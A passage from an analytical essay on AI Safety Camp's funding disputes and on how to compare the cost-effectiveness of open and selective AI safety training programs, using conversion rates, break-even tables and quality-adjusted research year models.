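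About six months later Ellen reported on Manifund that they had found enough money for back pay, salaries for a tenth edition, and some stipends in low-income countries. The tenth edition was again reduced, and by December 2024 the organisers were asking for money for the eleventh. With $15,000 they would support ten projects without running a full program, with $40,000 they could host 25 projects, and with $300,000 they could host 40 and pay stipends. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews charities in the field, had recently recommended the camp as the first place to donate for anyone who wanted to fund training for newcomers, and the organisers quoted him on Manifund.

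SFF then awarded the camp $200,000 in its 2025 round, including $110,000 from a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. The award was more than twice the LTFF's largest grant to the camp. The eleventh edition went ahead in 2026, and a twelfth is in preparation.

### "Lets try everything"

Linsefors accepts a project if it has a reasonable plan, could help under some coherent set of assumptions and is unlikely to do much harm. Her one strict requirement is that leads have thought about AI risk and how their plan could reduce it, and she discusses this with each of them. She and Ellen have never tried to pick only the projects that experts find promising. Linsefors argued that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people will find it only if they can follow their own ideas.

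A program run on this principle will host many projects that any one evaluator dislikes. We would therefore expect Habryka's lack of enthusiasm both if the policy were working and if the projects were poor. Only the projects' results could distinguish the two cases.

The organisers also stress that they reach people far from the Bay Area and London. They describe the camp as partly an incubator for collaborations that outlast the program. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, estimated in a testimonial that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp.

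Openness caused the most trouble over the stream Ellen called "do not build uncontrollable AI". Ellen believes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, cannot be made safe, and he accepts only projects that aim to stop or restrict AI development. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but welcomes more time to solve it. In the ninth edition, each organiser chose projects independently. Ellen had four projects and hoped to have 15 in the next edition if funding allowed.

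Peter Barnett, a former participant, worried that three of the four projects were advocacy, which could make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless". He also worried that newcomers might not realise how unusual Ellen's views were in the field. He would have been happier with a report on how lawyers could stop AI companies from using people's data than with an attempt to build a coalition to do it. Ellen answered that each project was carefully scoped. One would assess possible messages to Congress without running a campaign. Ellen had hesitated over that project until its lead recruited people with experience in policy communication.

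Kwa objected to Ellen's judgement. Ellen had repeatedly shared writing by an outside researcher, Forrest Landry, arguing that AGI cannot be controlled. Kwa was 90% sure that this writing was "obvious crankery" and doubted that someone who promoted it could recognise good research. Ellen defended the argument, though he admitted that he had shared some of the posts before they were ready. Bushnaq recalled that Ellen had posted similar things in 2022 and that the camp had still been excellent.

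Most projects were in Linsefors's stream, so doubts about Ellen's judgement are a weak reason to dismiss the whole camp. They are a better reason to withhold general funding, because a donor who thinks bad advocacy does real damage might expect four such projects to do more harm than the other 22 do good. In their appeal for the tenth edition, the organisers offered to earmark donations. But when a commenter later suggested letting funders pay for technical research alone, Ellen was reluctant, saying earmarked stipends would be a burden to administer and separate fundraising could create conflict between the organisers.

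Barnett, despite these worries, thought the camp was probably good overall.

### How much a refusal proves

Kwa had estimated an over 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. Habryka's explanation shows that at least one of them had a considered reason. Habryka had supported the camp four times, which makes his refusal more informative than one from someone unfamiliar with it.

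But both refusals largely reflected one person's opinion. According to the organisers, the same person had evaluated them for both SFF and the LTFF, and the reasons they reported match Habryka's. SFF's later grant of $200,000 is a further reason not to treat the first decision as conclusive.

Other refusals were largely unrelated to the camp's quality. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, mostly supported university courses and programs for people it considered highly promising. The organisers thought the camp did not fit those schemes and had not applied to them, but in early 2023 they made a short, unsuccessful request for money to replace the FTX funds. Ellen suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AGI companies had hurt their chances. A commenter outside the camp suggested that its hard-to-measure benefits put off donors who wanted a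 clear record of success or feared embarrassment if it went wrong.

Habryka wrote that a funder's decision to give or refuse a grant changed his view of a project only slightly, because there were few funders and little money had come from anyone but Open Philanthropy since the fall of FTX. A refusal also depends on what else the money could fund, so Habryka could think the camp did some good and still prefer to spend the LTFF's money elsewhere.

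### The end of the LTFF

The LTFF, which supported the early camps, is closing. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* in August 2026 that they were stepping back. The fund's head said that other work now seemed more valuable, and that the legal and reputational limits of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund, had increasingly affected which grants were worth considering. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total.

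Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. It funds field-building, and its staff expect most grants to be below $150,000, which is enough for the camp's cheaper budgets. But they wrote in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that they believe the field already has many ways to train people and too few ways to start organisations. The camp would probably have a better chance of a grant if it presented itself as an incubator, and its teams could also apply for their own first grants.

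The LTFF's old managers will distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking program that Habryka started. The program's first round is expected to distribute $15–25 million, roughly half of what the LTFF gave away in nine years. Habryka will take part, but each donor can choose which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them, so a donor who rates the camp's leads more highly than he does could still fund them.

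## Cost and expected value per participant

AI Safety Camp spends a few hundred or a few thousand dollars on each participant, while MATS spends tens of thousands. Funders often compare such programs by what each pays for a counterfactual researcher, meaning someone who works in AI safety and would not have done so without the program. The share of participants who become counterfactual researchers is the conversion rate, so

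value per dollar = (conversion rate × value per counterfactual researcher) / cost per participant.

The cost per counterfactual researcher is the cost per participant divided by the conversion rate. It is easier to estimate than the expected value per participant because it doesn't account for how good the researchers are.

The formula omits the research participants do during a program and any benefit from speeding up people who were already on their way into the field. It also treats unpaid time as free. A camp participant gives about 130 hours, worth $2,600 at $20 an hour, which is more than four times what the camp would spend per person on its smallest budget.

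### Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp

In January 2024 Holton and Yagudin of the research firm Arb estimated the camp's conversion rate. They looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all held online. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but never before it. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin counted 8 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

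They also surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies. Four people called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply, the conversion rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton estimated 5–10% and was 70% confident in that range.

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. For 100 participants, the cost per new researcher would be:

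| Yearly budget | At 10% conversion | At 5% conversion |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The assessment's headline range of $12,000–30,000 uses the two middle values, which pair the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. This pairing would make sense if stipends and paid staff doubled conversion, but Holton and Yagudin had no evidence on whether they do.

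The assessment compared the result with the $53,000 a year that the LTFF paid, on average, to people building up their skills. The camp looked cheaper even on the generous assumption that every such grant produces a researcher who would not otherwise have become one. But many people need both the camp and a grant. One commenter on the assessment had started with a camp project, attended MATS twice and then lived on research funding, so the camp's cost was only the first part of the cost of their becoming a researcher.

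The camp commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp. Holton investigated independently, though the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. The conflict of interest also affects the survey, because Leech was one of the few respondents who called the camp pivotal. The 7.9% figure depends on Holton's judgement of who changed course, not on the survey, and it leaves out anyone who went into policy or operations without publishing.

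A bigger problem is that the camp has changed, so a conversion rate from the old format may be too high or too low for the new one. The camp grew from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth, and it now relies on research leads, whom Habryka thought weaker than those of earlier years.

Better evidence has been slow to appear. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 training programs by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, found that only the camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had done so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programs had less reason to. He added that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results.

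### When a few researchers matter most

Thomas Kwa objected to counting researchers at all. If impact is heavy-tailed, with a few people producing most of the value, a program's worth depends much more on which people it turns into researchers than on how many. Kwa also checked the papers listed in AI Safety Camp's fundraising material and found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. The most recent edition he counted had 52 participants.

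Lucius Bushnaq answered that the list had only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had barely dropped. Linda Linsefors said the list covered only the camp's own projects, whereas most of the camp's value came from training people who published later, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. She agreed that heavy tails matter and said a lack of very successful alumni would count strongly against the camp, but she was unsure how many of its successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp.

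That is hard to settle, as Hobbhahn's career shows. Kidd quotes him as saying that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Both programs may have been necessary, in which case each can fairly count him among its results. But a funder who added the two programs' results together would count him twice.

Heavy tails also make track records hard to interpret. Suppose one researcher in 100 produces 100 units of value and the others produce 1 each, so that the average is about 2. A program that turns ten people into researchers then has an expected value of about 20. But about 90% of the time it will produce no exceptional researcher and a total of 10, and otherwise it will produce at least 109, so two equally good programs could easily have records that differ tenfold.

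Heavy-tailed returns favour selective programs only if their converts include more of the exceptional people. Kairos, which runs SPAR, also assumes heavy-tailed returns and pays most attention to roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants. An open program can therefore look for exceptional people too, after admission rather than before.

Thomas-Walters pointed out that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to reach the field without help. A program that admits them may produce very valuable researchers at a low conversion rate. But an organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, expected that the best three people in a class of 15 would often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and thought speeding up those three was the main reason to run the program.

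### Placement and conversion

Selective programs report strong career outcomes. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. According to Anthropic, over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time and over 65% published work from the fellowship. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, though Thomas-Walters found this figure only in recruitment posts. Kairos identified about 80 past participants in its programs with full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, but it gives no separate figure for SPAR.

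These figures are placement rates or counts of placements. The conversion rate is the placement rate minus the rate the same people would have reached without the program. If 45% of MATS's alumni would have entered the field anyway, its conversion rate is 30%. If 70% would have, it is 5%, about the same as the low estimate for the camp.

The share of alumni working in AI safety can be much larger than the share who entered the field because of a program. The organisers of an introductory AI safety course found that 123 of 342 alumni (36%) were working on AI safety roughly full-time, including 18 who had been doing so before the course. Of the other 105, only 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. The organisers thought that most of those 20 would not otherwise have entered the field, which implies that the course converted at most about 6% of its alumni. They credited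 the course with speeding up the other 85's entry into the field.

MATS's surveys give reasons to expect a gap there too. In its 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but 30% would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the program. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the placement rate could have been as low as 36% if none of the others worked in the field.

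In a later survey from 2025, alumni most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people), followed by strengthening their résumés (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a mentor's reference (21). The last three can help a candidate get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, which adds no one to the field. Anthropic's 35% is especially hard to interpret in this respect because the company both trains the fellows and decides how many to hire.

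Kidd answers that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If we count six months for each of these alumni, 100 fellows gain 12 years of research, equal to the work of between two and three converts with five-year careers. If transformative AI were only two years away, those 12 years would equal the work of six converts, so acceleration matters more to people who expect AI to advance quickly.

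Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including SPAR, LASR Labs and Astra, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants. She proposed comparing people just above and just below the admission cut-off, using existing scores and public career records. A commenter wanted MATS to go further and choose among its best applicants at random for one round. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and would not accept fellows they hadn't chosen.

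Her retrospective design avoids that problem, but she expected most programs to be too small to study alone. MATS may be large enough. If 75% of the 126 people offered places in summer 2026 and 45% of the 63 on the waiting list later worked in the field, the gap would be about four times its standard error. A gap of ten points would be only 1.4 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. Mentors preferred the people who got offers, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the program's effect, though people on the waiting list who joined other fellowships would narrow the gap.

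### A break-even case

The full cost of a MATS fellow is also uncertain. In late 2024 Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per additional scholar, a marginal cost that excludes much of the program's fixed cost. The current stipend and $24,000 of computing come to $43,200 before housing, food, offices and staff. Anthropic provides about $15,000 of computing a month, or $60,000 over four months, before any stipend.

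Suppose a selective program costs $60,000 per fellow and turns 30% of fellows into counterfactual researchers. Suppose an open program costs $3,000 per participant, as the camp would on its larger budget, and does the same for 5–10% of participants. The selective program then spends $200,000 per counterfactual researcher, and the open one spends $30,000–60,000. The selective program is better value only if its researchers are worth more than 3.3 to 6.7 times as much as the open program's, depending on the open program's conversion rate.

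| Change to the assumptions | Open program, per researcher | Selective program, per researcher | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000–60,000 | $200,000 | 3.3–6.7 |
| Open program costs $600 per participant | $6,000–12,000 | $200,000 | 17–33 |
| Open participants' time adds $2,600 each | $56,000–112,000 | $200,000 | 1.8–3.6 |
| Open program converts 1.6% | $187,500 | $200,000 | 1.1 |
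| Selective program costs $35,000 per fellow | $30,000–60,000 | $117,000 | 1.9–3.9 |
| Selective program converts 10% | $30,000–60,000 | $600,000 | 10–20 |
| Selective program converts 60% | $30,000–60,000 | $100,000 | 1.7–3.3 |
| Funder also pays $80,000 a year for five years | $430,000–460,000 | $600,000 | 1.3–1.4 |

A ratio between 3.3 and 6.7 is plausible if selection works moderately well. Suppose that only the best people produce value and that they convert at the same rate as everyone else. With the selection odds worked out earlier, the open program does better if admission scores and later performance correlate at 0.3, the two programs do about equally well at 0.5, and the selective program does better at 0.7.

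Apart from the very low conversion rate for the open program, the last row of the table shifts the result most in the selective program's favour. Holton and Yagudin estimated that the LTFF paid about $80,000 a year to support a researcher, and noted that much depends on who pays this cost. If a company or government hires the new researcher, the original funder gets the later work for free. If the same funder has to pay for it, training is a small part of the total cost, and the selective program's researchers need to be only 30–40% better than the open program's to justify its price.

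Counting mentor time can also reverse the ranking. If both programs give each participant 12 hours with a mentor who could work for either, the selective program uses 40 mentor hours per counterfactual researcher and the open one uses 120 to 240. If their researchers are equally valuable, the selective program becomes cheaper once a mentor's hour is worth more than $700 (at 5% conversion in the open program) or about $2,100 (at 10%). If the selective program's researchers are worth twice as much, those thresholds fall to about $180 and $700.

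Holton and Yagudin give base salaries of $200,000–300,000 for technical staff at private organisations, or $100–150 an hour. A package worth $1 million with equity comes to $500 an hour. Pay may understate the value of the best mentors, whom Kidd considers much rarer than strong fellows. But if Linsefors is right that the camp's leads would not otherwise be mentoring at MATS, no price for mentor time would reverse the ranking of the two programs. Charging $500 an hour would then raise only the selective program's cost, from $200,000 to $220,000 per researcher.

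### Counting research years

Cost-effectiveness models that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, commissioned in 2023 measure years of research instead of researchers. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). For each participant,

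QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) d*t*,

where *s* converts other kinds of researcher into research scientists, *a* is ability and the integral runs over a career. The benefit of a program is the difference between its participants' expected total with it and without it. This method can therefore count acceleration and a move to more useful topics, both of which the conversion rate ignores.

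The Center for AI Safety estimated how many quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) student programs produced per $1 million. Its estimates were 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, which served high school students, 19 for a summer course, 140 for a university student group, and 340 for undergraduate research stipends. Many of the inputs were guesses, and the center presented the results as a starting point for discussion.

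A rough conversion in the discussion of Arb's assessment put the camp at about 75 QARYs per $1 million, based on a cost of $30,000 per researcher, a ten-year career, and half of the converts becoming research scientists. The same method gives about 11 QARYs per $1 million for a selective program that spends $200,000 per researcher, before any adjustment for ability. The case for selection therefore depends on that adjustment, as in the break-even example.

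The models also discount research by 20% for each year it is delayed, because early work can shape a young field. A three-year delay before a camp participant starts productive research would cut the camp's figure of 75 roughly in half. The discount lowers the estimated value of programs for beginners, but Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to have an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years.

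### The applicant's own expected value

Applicants face a smaller version of the same calculation. Pivotal offers people considering its fellowship a calculator that treats an application as a bet:

expected value = *p* × (stipend + intangible value − income given up) − cost of applying + £10,

where *p* is the chance of acceptance, the intangible value covers career benefits and the good the person hopes to do, and the £10 is for what the applicant learns by applying.

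In one of the calculator's examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of acceptance, would receive a £7,500 stipend, values the intangible benefits at £8,000 and would give up £3,000 of part-time income. The application takes four hours, which cost £80 at £20 an hour. The expected value is 0.02 × £12,500 − £80 + £10, or £180, so applying is worthwhile. In another example, an early-career professional has a 10% chance, values the intangible benefits at £10,000 and would give up £16,000 of income. At £60 an hour, applying would lose them £20 on average if it took three hours but gain them £40 if it took two. Pivotal shortened its application partly because of such results.

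One reader objected that many applicants would otherwise spend the time on a different application, and that a few strong candidates have a good chance of acceptance while most have almost none. The second point matters a lot because the intangible value is large and subjective, so an applicant who overrates both that value and their chance of acceptance can justify almost any application.

The calculator also measures the benefit to one applicant, who may be taking a place from another. The field gains only the difference between that benefit and what the other applicant would have gained, while every applicant's hours count as a cost. If the 2,368 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 each spent three hours applying, they spent about 59 hours per place. At $30 an hour, that adds nearly $1,800 to the cost per fellow.

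A part-time program can cost an applicant nearly as much as a full-time one. After the stipend, the professional in Pivotal's example would lose £8,500 in income by taking the fellowship. AI Safety Camp would let the same person keep the job, but the 130 hours it takes would be worth £7,800 at £60 an hour.
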